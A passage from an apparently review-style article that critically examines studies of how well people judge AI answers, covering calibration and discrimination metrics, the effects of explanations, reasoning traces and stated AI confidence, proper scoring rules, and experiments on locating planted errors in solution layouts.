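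Now suppose four users each give ten verdicts, of which six are right.

| User | Stated confidence | Calibration bias | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| B | 90% when right, 60% when wrong | +0.18 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1 |
| C | Always 50% | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| D | Always 90% | +0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

User A has perfect calibration, but nobody could use A's confidence to decide which verdicts to check again. User B is overconfident on average, but anyone who noticed the pattern in B's confidence could pick out all four mistakes. B's bias is smaller than B's ECE because B is slightly underconfident about right verdicts and very overconfident about wrong ones. These errors partly cancel in the bias but add up in the ECE. B and D have the same ECE, although D's confidence contains no information.

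The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. If verdicts with the same stated confidence go into one group, it splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the average squared difference between each group's stated confidence and its share of correct answers. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's share of correct answers and the overall share, p, so it is large when accuracy differs across confidence levels. Uncertainty is p × (1 − p). For A, the sum is 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. For B, it is 0.15 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.15, which is better than A's because B's discrimination outweighs its poor calibration.

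The uncertainty part depends only on how often people are right, not on how well they judge themselves. Someone who is right 90% of the time and always says 90% has a Brier score of 0.09, which is better than B's, but has no discrimination. If an explanation makes a task easier, Brier scores will tend to improve even if people are no better at telling which of their answers are wrong.

The AUC has a similar weakness, because the same person will usually have a higher AUC on an easier task. If a task is so hard that people guess every answer, even someone with good self-knowledge can't tell which guesses were right. But in *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) recommend the AUC over simple correlations between confidence and accuracy, because a general tendency to give high or low ratings doesn't distort it.

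### People's confidence in the AI's answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each participant rated 40 answers with explanations, without seeing the probability the model assigned to its answer.

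In the main comparison, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations. Steyvers and colleagues compared these people's confidence with the models' confidence. They called the difference in ECE the calibration gap and the difference in AUC the discrimination gap. The last row for each model comes from a later experiment, in which the explanation's wording matched the model's confidence.

| Model | Whose confidence | ECE | AUC |
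|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | The model's | 0.104 | 0.751 |
| GPT-3.5 | People's, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 |
| GPT-3.5 | People's, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | The model's | 0.154 | 0.746 |
| PaLM 2 | People's, ordinary explanations | 0.291 | 0.602 |
| PaLM 2 | People's, matched wording | 0.225 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | The model's | 0.141 | 0.781 |
| GPT-4o | People's, ordinary explanations | 0.165 | 0.593 |
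| GPT-4o | People's, matched wording | 0.111 | 0.689 |

The models' internal probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers fairly well, but people who read the explanations did only slightly better than chance. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than others.

The discrimination gap is the more convincing of the two. To get a wide range of difficulty, the researchers picked questions on which the models' confidence was spread evenly from low to high, so the models were wrong unusually often. GPT-4o was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but on only 63% of those in the experiment. A participant who correctly expected it to get about 85% of trivia questions right in general would have looked overconfident by 22 points. The choice of questions can't explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on the overall level of confidence.

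The ECE figures also describe groups, because 40 ratings per person are too few to fill the bins. If a bin contains a single answer that someone rated at 70%, the difference between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 when the answer is right and 0.7 when it is wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated person would average 0.42 on such bins. Pooling everyone's ratings solves this but can hide individual errors. Suppose two people each give 70% to the same number of answers, and half of the first person's set and 90% of the second's are correct. Across both sets 70% are correct, so the pooled ECE is zero even though both people are miscalibrated.

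#### Length and wording

In a further experiment, 179 people saw responses in nine versions, which combined three levels of stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The versions with no explanation gave only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", which is about nine words long.

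People's confidence followed the wording closely. They were also more confident when explanations were longer, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement. Both figures are low partly because each question appeared with every wording, so "I am sure" didn't indicate that the answer was right.

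Steyvers and colleagues then tested the effect of matching an explanation's wording to the model's internal confidence. From the ratings they had already collected, they kept only those in which the two matched, such as "not sure" for low probabilities. In these ratings, people's AUC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than with ordinary explanations, and their ECE was lower.

This was a simulation, since no participant saw only matched explanations. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give good results on the same data. The choice affected the results somewhat. For GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.694 with the best cut-offs and 0.649 averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, compared with 0.589 for ordinary explanations. People who saw matched explanations throughout might learn to rely more on the wording, which would make the real effect larger.

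The improvement came from information about the model's confidence, which ordinary explanations had left out. The result for the bare statements suggests that the models' arguments contributed little. The improvement didn't lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and the two matched 82% of the time. When they differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Knowing that an answer is probably wrong doesn't tell a person which of the other three options is right.

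Well-calibrated confidence does help people who can decline to answer or ask someone else. In the payoff example, where accepting a wrong answer loses twice as much as accepting a right one gains, accepting is worthwhile only if the answer has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. If their confidence is well calibrated, they can apply that rule directly.

### People's confidence in their own answers

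Explanations don't always make people more confident. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), AI advice raised people's average confidence slightly, and adding explanations had no clear further effect. But in Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, students became more confident over the three stages, although the explanations in the last stage didn't raise their accuracy.

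Average confidence can also be misleading. When Lukassen and colleagues gave their language-model readers fuller information about a forecast, the readers' confidence in their wrong answers rose from 3.46 to 3.90 on a five-point scale. The researchers call this the definition of overconfidence. But the readers' confidence also became slightly more informative. Higher confidence was associated with lower accuracy when they lacked the fuller information, and very weakly with higher accuracy when they had it.

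#### An experiment with reasoning traces

The largest of these experiments is *Explaining Too Much?*, by Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026). Its 559 participants answered ten law school entrance questions, each with five options, and had to consult an AI chatbot at least once per question. One group saw only the AI's answers, another saw answers with a summary of the reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning trace. The AI alone answered five of the ten questions correctly.

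After each question, participants rated their confidence in their own answer on a slider from "unsure" to "certain". At the end, they estimated how many of the ten questions they had got right. The confidence gap in the table is average confidence on right answers minus average confidence on wrong ones.

| Measure | Answer only (187 people) | Summary (189) | Full trace (183) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
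| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Average confidence, from 0 to 100 | 80.7 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Calibration bias | 0.189 | 0.222 | 0.265 |
| Confidence gap | 0.065 | 0.062 | 0.047 |
| AUC | 0.586 | 0.587 | 0.562 |
| Brier score | 0.289 | 0.296 | 0.342 |

Every group overestimated its score by about two questions. People who saw full traces got significantly fewer questions right than those who saw only the answers, and their overestimation, calibration bias and Brier score were all significantly larger. Summaries made no significant difference to any of these. No format significantly changed either measure of discrimination (the confidence gap and the AUC). People's estimates of their scores barely correlated with their actual scores (0.07 to 0.10).

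All three average Brier scores are worse than the 0.25 that a person gets by always saying 50%. People's confidence was slightly informative, at about five or six points higher on right answers, but their overconfidence worsened their scores by more than this improved them. The reported averages and spreads imply that each group would have scored about the same if everyone had given their own average confidence on all ten questions.

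These Brier scores depend on reading the slider as a probability. Someone who set it to 80 may have meant "fairly sure" rather than "right eight times out of ten", and a slider labelled "unsure" at one end doesn't show which point means a 50% chance of being right. The AUC avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the ratings. The final estimate avoids it too, because participants gave a number of questions. That estimate was also far too high, so the overconfidence is probably real.

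In Fernandes and colleagues' study, average confidence and estimated scores were nearly the same with full traces as with answers only. This suggests that the traces did not inflate people's confidence in their own performance, although the researchers write that they did. People who saw full traces were more miscalibrated because they got fewer questions right and didn't notice. Their lower accuracy also raised the group's Brier score by bringing the share of right answers closer to half, where the uncertainty part of the score is largest. This effect accounts for about a third of the difference from the answer-only group, and overconfidence accounts for the rest.

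Fernandes and colleagues conclude that participants overestimated their scores because they took a pleasant interaction as evidence of their own success. Participants with traces found the chatbot more interesting and exciting, and those who found it more exciting overestimated their scores more. But participants rated the chatbot after finishing the questions, so those who thought they had done well may have liked it more for that reason.

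#### What the full-trace group had to cope with

It's hard to say whether the trace itself lowered people's scores, because that group saw output from a different model. GPT-5 produced the answers and summaries for the other two groups, but its full reasoning is hidden, so the researchers used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, for the full traces. They chose questions on which the two models did equally well, but the models may still differ in style and in how convincing their mistakes are.

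The full-trace group was also the only one that had to press a button to see the AI's final answer after reading the trace. The researchers added the button to make people think before seeing the answer, and argue that this should have helped. It may have, but some people may have wrongly inferred the AI's answer from a long trace, or moved on without pressing the button. To isolate the effect of the trace, an experiment would have to use one model and reveal its answer in the same way to everyone.

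The comparison between answers and summaries has neither problem. It shows that summaries raised trust and enjoyment without improving scores, calibration or discrimination.

Participants also completed a questionnaire about how carefully they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking while working with AI, but their answers did not identify who was well calibrated. Those who rated themselves higher were more confident (a correlation of 0.33) and more overconfident, and their confidence was, if anything, slightly less informative. In written comments, about 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group described forming their own answer before comparing it with the AI's.

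### When the AI states its confidence

If explanations leave people unsure which answers to trust, showing the AI's confidence might be a simpler solution. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested this before chatbots were common. Its 72 participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, using facts such as age, education and occupation, and could then switch to an AI's prediction. Some participants also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right in similar cases.

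People who saw the AI's confidence switched to its prediction more often when that confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see it switched about equally often at all confidence levels. Yet showing the confidence didn't significantly improve the accuracy of people's final predictions. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time. The AI was more accurate at every confidence level, so replacing its prediction with their own didn't help on average, even when it was unsure. When it was very sure, they usually agreed with it already.

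Palod and colleagues also conclude from work of this kind that people can't tell right answers from wrong ones within the same confidence band. If an AI gives 20 answers with a calibrated confidence of 80%, the user can expect four mistakes but can't tell from the score which answers are wrong. An explanation could in principle add that information. Zhang and colleagues also tested explanations, using bars to show how each fact had influenced the prediction, and found no effect on when people relied on the AI. But only nine people saw these explanations, too few to show that they don't work.

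#### Confidence that points the wrong way

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an AI's stated confidence is misleading. The researchers gave 184 people 20 five-option logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw advice from a simulated AI that expressed high, medium or low confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles.

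Fregosi and colleagues called the AI's confidence calibrated if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Its confidence was calibrated on eight puzzles and miscalibrated on seven others. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after calibrated advice and by only 2 after miscalibrated advice.

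The researchers also calculated two indices from people's choices. In both, a value above 1 means that the harmful choice was more common. The first divides how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice by how often they kept it. It was 0.14 when the wrong advice came with low confidence and 0.46 when it came with high confidence. The second divides how often people kept a wrong answer despite right advice by how often they switched. It rose from 0.53 when the AI was confident to 5.96 when it was not. An AI that sounded unsure when it was right therefore seems to have done more harm than one that sounded sure when it was wrong. This fits with a pilot in which people solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone, so they had few right answers to lose.

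However, Fregosi and colleagues use "calibration" to mean something closer to discrimination. A single answer can't be calibrated or miscalibrated, since an AI that is right in 80% of the cases where it says 80% will still be wrong in the other 20%. They would count each of those mistakes as miscalibrated. An AI with high confidence on every right answer and low confidence on every wrong one would have perfect discrimination, which no real system has on hard questions. The 20-point gain therefore shows how people respond when confidence is high on right answers and low on wrong ones, not what better calibration would achieve in an ordinary AI.

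The two kinds of advice also came with different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so some of the difference may be due to them. The general finding is still believable because people clearly followed the confidence labels. They also rated confident advice as more useful than unsure advice (2.48 versus 1.87 on a four-point scale).

### Paying people for honest confidence

People may overstate their confidence to look competent or understate it to seem modest. They may also leave the confidence slider at its starting position. Researchers can discourage this with a bonus, but only if people earn the most, on average, by reporting their true confidence.

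An experiment rewards people for exaggerating their confidence if it pays them in proportion to their stated confidence when a verdict is right and deducts the same amount when it is wrong. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that a verdict is right, and the most they can win or lose is 10 cents. Reporting 70% earns them 0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 7 = 2.8 cents on average, while reporting 100% earns them 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 cents.

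A strictly proper scoring rule is one under which a person expects the best score only by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score is such a rule. If the true belief is p and the report is c, the expected score is

p × (1 − c)² + (1 − p) × c² = p × (1 − p) + (c − p)².

A person's expected Brier score is lowest when the confidence they report, c, equals their actual belief, p. Someone who is 70% sure of an answer expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70%, 0.25 if they report 50% or 90%, and 0.30 if they report 100%. A researcher can therefore encourage honest reports by paying a bonus that shrinks as the Brier score grows.

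Small exaggerations carry little penalty under this rule. Someone who is 70% confident but reports 80% worsens their expected score by only 0.01, or half a cent if the bonus is 50 cents multiplied by one minus the score. Participants are also unlikely to work out the algebra, so it may be enough to tell them truthfully that honest reports earn the most and let them practise with feedback.

Some people would accept a lower average payment to avoid the risk of a very small one, and they will move their reports towards 50%. A lottery can remove this motive. The researcher draws a random number between 0 and 100. If it is below the person's stated confidence, they win a prize when their verdict is right. Otherwise they get a lottery ticket with that percentage chance of winning the prize. If someone is 70% confident but reports 90%, a draw of 80 leaves them with what they believe is a 70% chance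 of the prize, when an honest report would have given them an 80% chance. Honest reporting gives the best chance of the prize, however much the person dislikes risk.

People who choose the answer themselves can game the Brier score. On a five-option question, someone could pick an obviously absurd option, report 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Researchers can prevent this by also paying enough for correct answers to make the trick unprofitable. The problem doesn't arise when researchers ask for the probability that the AI's answer is right, because participants can't choose that answer.

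Fernandes and colleagues promised participants an extra 40 pence if they estimated their total score exactly, but eventually paid it to everyone. The promise gave participants a reason to name their most likely score rather than their average expected score, which can differ. It gave them no reason to be careful with the slider, which supplied all four trial-level measures.

### How many questions per person?

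Ten questions per person are enough to estimate a group's average confidence and accuracy, but too few to measure one person's discrimination well. If someone gets six answers right and four wrong, and their confidence is unrelated to whether they are right, their expected AUC is 0.5. But it is calculated from only 24 pairs of answers, so by chance it could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The standard deviation from chance alone would be about 0.2, which is roughly the spread Fernandes and colleagues found among their participants. A high AUC in their data is therefore very weak evidence that a person has good judgement. One participant had no AUC because all ten of their answers were right.

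More elaborate measures need far more data. Meta-d′, which Fleming and Lau recommend, accounts for the effect of task difficulty. It is the d′ that a person with ideal self-knowledge would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the person's actual d′ gives a ratio of 1 if they use all the evidence behind their decisions when rating their confidence, and 0.7 if 30% of that evidence is lost.

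*Measuring metacognitive performance* recommends that studies of this ratio use at least 400 trials per person and a task on which people are right about 80% of the time. If people are right only 60% of the time, about 1,000 trials are needed to get even a moderate correlation of 0.6 between repeated measurements. In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, the answer-only participants took 43 minutes for the whole session of ten questions. At that pace, 400 questions would take nearly 29 hours, so the researchers left the ratio out.

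Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures by altering existing data. He lowered confidence on a few right answers and raised it on a few wrong ones, then checked how far each measure fell. All 17 fell, and altering 2% of the ratings lowered them by an average of about one standard deviation with 400 trials, but only a third of one with 50. Most of the measures also gave inconsistent results when the same people returned on another day, so they are doubtful tools for identifying who judges their own work well.

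Comparisons between large groups are much more reliable, because individual errors average out. Fernandes and colleagues had more than 180 people per group, so the margin of error for a difference in AUC between two groups is only about 0.04. Their data therefore make it unlikely that summaries raised the AUC by more than about 0.04 over answers alone, or that full traces, as presented in the study, raised it by more than about 0.02.

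## Experiments in which people look for errors in structured reasoning

In these experiments, researchers ask people to point to the mistake in a solution. If people could only accept or reject the answer, someone who noticed that the solution wrongly converts 120 inches to 12 feet would get the same credit as someone who rejected it on a hunch. Researchers usually start with a correct solution, plant one error in it, and ask people whether the solution contains an error, in which step, and sometimes of what type.

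### How the task works

*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), which tests language models as markers of school algebra, uses three versions of a solution. In the correct version, every step is valid. In the incorrect version, one step contains an error that carries through the later steps to a wrong final answer, as in the tile solution. The "tricky" version also contains a false step but ends with the right answer. Someone who can work out the bathroom's area on their own could reject 60 square feet without reading any steps. If the same solution ended with the correct answer, 50, they would have to read the steps to find the error.

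Three measures are common:

- **Detection rate**: the share of flawed solutions that people call flawed.
- **False-alarm rate**: the share of correct solutions that people call flawed.
- **Error localisation**: the share of flawed solutions in which people name the step where the reasoning goes wrong.

Researchers calculate localisation in two ways. Suppose people see 100 flawed solutions, call 80 of them flawed, and identify the faulty step in 60. Localisation is 60% if measured over all the flawed solutions, but 75% if measured over only the ones people noticed. The second figure can be misleading because it leaves out the errors people missed. If they noticed only the 20 most obvious errors and located 19 of them, that figure would be 95%.

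People can also disagree about which step is wrong. In the tile solution, step 5 gives a false area, but only because step 4 gave a false length, so a researcher would count the answer "step 5" as a miss. If the error is a missing step, participants have nothing on the screen to point to.

Naming the type of error is harder still. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, participants who had found the step containing the error named the planted type only 43 times out of 109. This may be partly because the categories overlap. Someone who turns 120 inches into 12 feet may have divided wrongly or may believe that a foot has 10 inches, and the written step looks the same in both cases.

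### Planted errors and natural ones

Researchers who plant an error know where it is and can show the same mistake in every format. Finding natural errors takes much more work. For *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), ten annotators labelled 13 reasoning traces, which contained 2,030 sentences. Natural traces also contain mistakes that the model later corrects, so the question "Which step is wrong?" can have no single answer. In one subtraction problem from the same project, the model did not reduce the thousands digit after borrowing from it, later got impossible values, and went back several times to adjust earlier digits.

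Planted errors may not resemble the errors people meet in practice. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) compared planted errors with GPT-4's own. Its experiments planted calculation errors, but only seven of 74 wrong solutions that GPT-4 had produced without planted errors contained a calculation error carried through the later steps.

Artificial errors can also be tidier than real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), raters mistook 84% of a language model's faulty programs for students' work, and found the model's programs more plausible than the students' own. The model had mostly made clean, single mistakes, such as a wrong condition. The students' errors were more varied and often didn't fit any of the main categories. A solution with one planted error and otherwise perfect working resembles the model's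 programs, so people may find planted errors easier to isolate than real ones.

Matching the types of planted errors to natural ones may not be enough either. In multiplication problems, *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) planted errors, which covered nearly all the mistakes the models made themselves. Models trained on these examples still didn't learn to correct their own mistakes. People may differ from models, but the result is a reason not to assume that skill at finding planted errors carries over to natural ones.

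Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested people on natural errors but did not ask them to locate any. Nineteen students who had passed a screening test judged whether AI answers to competition mathematics problems were right, as half of them were. The students judged 83.6% correctly when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. Each figure comes from about 150 judgements, so the difference could easily be chance. The students also had little room to improve. Still, the reasoning did not obviously help them, although they could have checked it step by step.

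### The same steps in four layouts

Zhou and colleagues ran the largest of the experiments that compare layouts. They recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities and excluded four whose times were unusually short or long. Each of the other 125 saw ten solutions to school mathematics problems, all in one of four formats. The solutions had four to seven steps.

The baseline format was plain text. The interactive text format showed one step at a time, with buttons to move forwards and back. The problem and a summary of its quantities stayed visible in a panel on the left, and each quantity kept the same colour throughout. The pseudo-code and graph formats also had the panel, the colours and the buttons. A language model tagged the facts, steps and calculations in each solution, then produced all four versions from the tagged text, so every format contained the same reasoning and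 the same error.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Error located | Average seconds per solution (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 (40.9) |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 (35.8) |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 (37.9) |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 (41.4) |

All three interactive formats significantly outperformed plain text on both verdicts and localisation. The verdicts didn't differ significantly among the three.

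#### Answering "incorrect" every time

Nine out of ten solutions were flawed, so answering "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, better than the average in any of the four groups. The participants clearly didn't do this, but smaller differences in how often the groups answered "incorrect" could still have affected the results. A group that rejected a random 79% of the solutions would be right 73.5% of the time, the same as the text group, and one that rejected a random 94.5% would be right 85.6% of the time, the same as the graph group. The whole improvement in verdicts could therefore have come from people answering "incorrect" more often, without getting any better at telling good solutions from bad ones.

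The false-alarm rate would settle the matter, but each participant saw only one correct solution. With about 31 judgements of correct solutions per format, the rate has a margin of error of well over 10 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues plot these judgements separately, but their main comparison combines them with judgements of incorrect solutions.

The balanced score that Zhu and colleagues propose avoids this problem. They divide answers into right and wrong, then divide each group again by whether the rater could judge the answer correctly without seeing the reasoning. The score is the average success rate across the four groups. Someone who rejects everything scores 0 in both groups of right answers and 1 in both groups of wrong ones, for an average of 0.5, the same as guessing. Even a simple average of the success rates on correct and flawed solutions would have avoided the problem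 in the experiment with the four layouts.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that they wanted every participant to see all nine types of error. A balanced test would then have needed 18 solutions, and they feared that people would get tired and careless. With ten solutions, the session took 20 to 30 minutes. The concern is reasonable, but the researchers could have given each person five correct solutions and five flawed ones, rotating the types of error from person to person.

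#### Why localisation is better evidence

Someone who rejects every solution still has to say which step is wrong. With four to seven steps, a random guess is right about 19% of the time, far below the 66% to 85% in the experiment. Extra suspicion also can't explain much of the 19-point difference between the formats. If the graph group had rejected 15% more of the flawed solutions than the text group and guessed the step each time, its localisation rate would have risen by only about 3 percentage points.

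This calculation assumes that the localisation figures cover all the flawed solutions, though the paper isn't entirely clear about this. If they cover only the solutions that participants rejected, then rejecting more solutions and guessing the faulty step would have lowered the figure. Either way, people who saw the graph were better at finding the error.

The imbalance may still have raised localisation in every group. A participant who has seen several flawed solutions in a row has good reason to keep looking when they can't find a mistake. Someone using an AI that is usually right has less reason to, and may stop after a quick look. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which format makes errors easier to find than about how many errors people would find in ordinary use.

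#### Times and test results

People were 6.8 seconds faster with the graph than with text, but no two formats differed significantly in time. If the standard deviations in the table describe differences between people, the margin of error for comparing two groups is about 20 seconds. The abstract still lists faster responses among the benefits of the interactive formats. People were also more accurate with these formats, so there is no sign that they gave up speed for accuracy.

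The paper also reports the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for verdicts, localisation and time. Three different outcomes would almost never produce the same number, so at least two are probably copying mistakes. The value fits the verdicts best, because the follow-up tests show a larger difference between text and graph for localisation than for verdicts, and no significant differences for time. The follow-up tests have different values for verdicts and localisation, so the main findings don't depend on the repeated number.

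#### Which feature helped?

The graph performed best, but much of its benefit may have come from features it shared with the other interactive formats. Switching from plain to interactive text raised localisation by 13 points, and the graph added only another 6. The plain text had no coloured quantities, summary or buttons, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Participants' ratings don't settle the question either. Of those who used the graph, 97% were neutral or positive about seeing one step at a time, compared with 57% of those who used pseudo-code, who may have seen the whole program at once. The graph got the highest satisfaction ratings, but interactive text users were the most keen to study mathematics with their format in future. Each participant had seen only one format, so nobody was choosing between them.

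Zhou and colleagues also compared the formats separately for each type of error and found no significant differences. They suggest that the benefits apply to errors in general rather than to particular types. That may be true, but each participant saw each type only once, so every comparison of two formats rests on about 62 judgements. The experiment could have missed even a large difference, such as a graph being much better for unit conversions but useless for missing steps.

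### Six ways of asking for an answer

Lim and colleagues got a less favourable result for structure. They asked GPT-5 to solve problems with six prompting methods and showed people the solutions. One method asked for an answer directly, another asked the model to think step by step, and a third took a majority vote over several solutions. The other three asked for a plan followed by its execution, a series of subproblems, or a solution that followed a reusable template.

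The problems covered arithmetic, logic, and factual questions that required several pieces of information. The researchers started with 140 problems and kept only the 27 that GPT-5 had solved correctly with every method, so that people wouldn't prefer a format just because it had led to better answers. They planted errors in versions of nine problems. Each of the 50 participants looked for errors in a single problem. They saw it in all six formats, in random order, and only some of the versions contained errors.

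The percentages in the main results are based on small numbers, which are listed in the appendix. The localisation column below includes all flawed solutions, but Lim and colleagues count only those in which the participant named a step.

| Format | Flawed solutions flagged | Correct solutions flagged | Planted error located | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 26 | 3 |
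| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 24 | 11 |
| Several solutions with a vote | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 46 | 0 |
| Plan, then execution | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 24 | 13 |
| Subproblems | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 26 | 11 |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 27 | 7 |

With plain steps, people raised the fewest false alarms and were best at locating errors, although slightly more people preferred the plan. Detection rates hardly differed between formats, ranging from 92% for plain steps to 96% for the highest.

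The result for false alarms is weak. People wrongly flagged two correct solutions with plain steps and five with a plan, a difference that would often arise by chance. Lim and colleagues emphasize that people saw the most non-existent errors with subproblems, the format they had most often chosen as the easiest for locating errors, but that contrast also depends on three extra false alarms.

The localisation result is stronger. People found the planted error in 21 of 24 flawed solutions with plain steps but in only 12 of 24 with a plan. If the judgements were independent, chance would produce a difference this large only about once in a hundred experiments. However, the flawed solutions in these two formats came from only six problems, so one or two badly placed errors could account for much of the difference. People also found more errors with plain steps than with subproblems, 21 of 24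 against 19 of 26, but this difference is too small to mean much. That comparison also mixes subjects, because only the subproblem and template formats included factual questions with planted errors.

#### Seeing one problem six times

A participant who has just read a correct solution to the tile problem knows that the area is 50 square feet. If the next version gives 60, the participant knows it is wrong and can compare the two to find the error. This may be why people flagged over 90% of the flawed solutions in every format. But someone who accepts a flawed version first may then reject a correct one because its answer is different.

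Since the order was random, this carry-over probably didn't favour any one format. But it makes the detection rates a poor guide to how people would do with a single explanation, and it may have hidden differences between formats by bringing every format's rate close to 100%. The researchers could check for this by comparing only the first version each participant saw, but that would leave about eight people per format.

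#### Does a reliance rating measure calibration?

Lim and colleagues also report on what they call trust calibration. For a separate problem, participants rated each format from 1 to 5 on how far they would rely on the reasoning in a real decision and whether they would verify it first. Plain steps had the highest average rating for reliance (4.04), and the direct answer had the lowest (3.32).

These averages can't show calibration, because the participants seem to have rated only correct solutions. The researchers would have to collect the same ratings for flawed solutions and check whether those ratings are lower.

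The ratings also give little support to the claim that the preferred formats combine high trust with a low willingness to verify. On the verification scale, where higher numbers mean less intention to check, the plan averaged 2.64 and plain steps 2.44, a difference smaller than the margin of error of about 0.4 on each average. Plain steps also had a higher reliance rating than the plan, so by this standard they would be just as worrying.

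### Why the two studies disagree

Zhou and colleagues found that structure helped people find errors, while Lim and colleagues found that plain steps worked best. The most important difference between the experiments is probably whether the content changed along with the format. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with four layouts, the graph and the text contained the same steps. In Lim and colleagues' experiment with six prompts, GPT-5 wrote a new solution for each format, and the researchers then planted errors in each one separately. Their experiment therefore compared ways of generating an explanation as well as ways of displaying one. The version with a plan could be longer, use different intermediate results, or contain an error that was harder to see. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length, wording and detail may have affected their results.

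The "plain" solutions in Lim and colleagues' experiment were displayed as separate steps, and participants chose the faulty step from a list. This format is closer to the other experiment's interactive text, which also divided the solution into clear steps, than to a block of prose. Both experiments fit the idea that a short list of distinct steps makes errors easy to locate. Neither tested the other's main alternatives, since one had no plans or subproblems and the other had no graphs or pseudo-code.

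Interactivity could also matter, because buttons that reveal one step at a time may make people look at each step, whereas readers of a static plan can skip from the outline to the answer. Some evidence suggests that planning formats don't direct attention very well. When Lim and colleagues asked people which step mattered most for the final answer, agreement was low for every format. It was 0.30 for plain steps, 0.26 for plans and 0.11 for templates, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance.

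Finally, the base rate of flawed solutions was 90% in one experiment and about half in the other. This difference alone can reverse which format leads to more correct verdicts. With the detection and false-alarm rates that Lim and colleagues report, people would be right 92% of the time with plain steps and 88% with a plan if half the solutions were flawed, but 92% with plain steps and 94% with a plan if 90% were flawed. The base rate can't explain the disagreement about localisation, though, because people found the planted error far less often with plans than with plain steps.

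#### Other evidence on redrawn reasoning

Redrawing the same content also helped in a small experiment with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) showed 20 participants records of ten real agent sessions, either as ordinary text logs or as diagrams of linked actions. Each participant saw five records in each form and never saw the same record twice, which avoids the carry-over problem. With the diagrams, participants answered 95% of the questions correctly and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the logs.

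These are large effects, but the diagram marked failed actions in red, which showed people where to look. Software can detect a failed command, but it gets no such signal in the tile solution, where the error is treating 120 inches as 12 feet. The 95% also isn't a localisation rate, because the questions covered what the agent had done and why something had gone wrong, as well as where.

Graphs may also lose their advantage when the reasoning gets longer. *ReTrace* (2025) dropped a graph from its main study after a pilot with four experts, because crossing lines in dense traces made it no better than reading from left to right or top to bottom. The tool in *When the Chain Breaks* draws links between steps in much longer traces. Its 16 users gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but some complained that they couldn't tell which steps the lines connected. They didn't try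 the task with plain text, and the paper reports their ratings but not how often they found the errors. The software that marked suspected errors for them was also wrong about seven times out of ten. Evidence that a seven-step graph helps students with school mathematics is therefore only weak evidence that a hundred-step graph would help.

Rewriting natural solutions may hide errors. Zhu and colleagues had solutions by three models rewritten in a more structured style and asked other models to judge them. On problems from the collection that Zhou and colleagues used, the balanced score fell by 0.02 to 0.05. The judges weren't people, and the rewriting changed the words as well as the layout. Still, a model that tidies up a solution might remove a hesitation or an awkward step that would have made a reader suspicious. Researchers can avoid this by keeping every step and changing only how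 the solution looks.

### An experiment that would decide

A better comparison would vary the layout, the interactivity and the wording separately. A researcher could take each solution, with and without its planted error, and prepare five versions:

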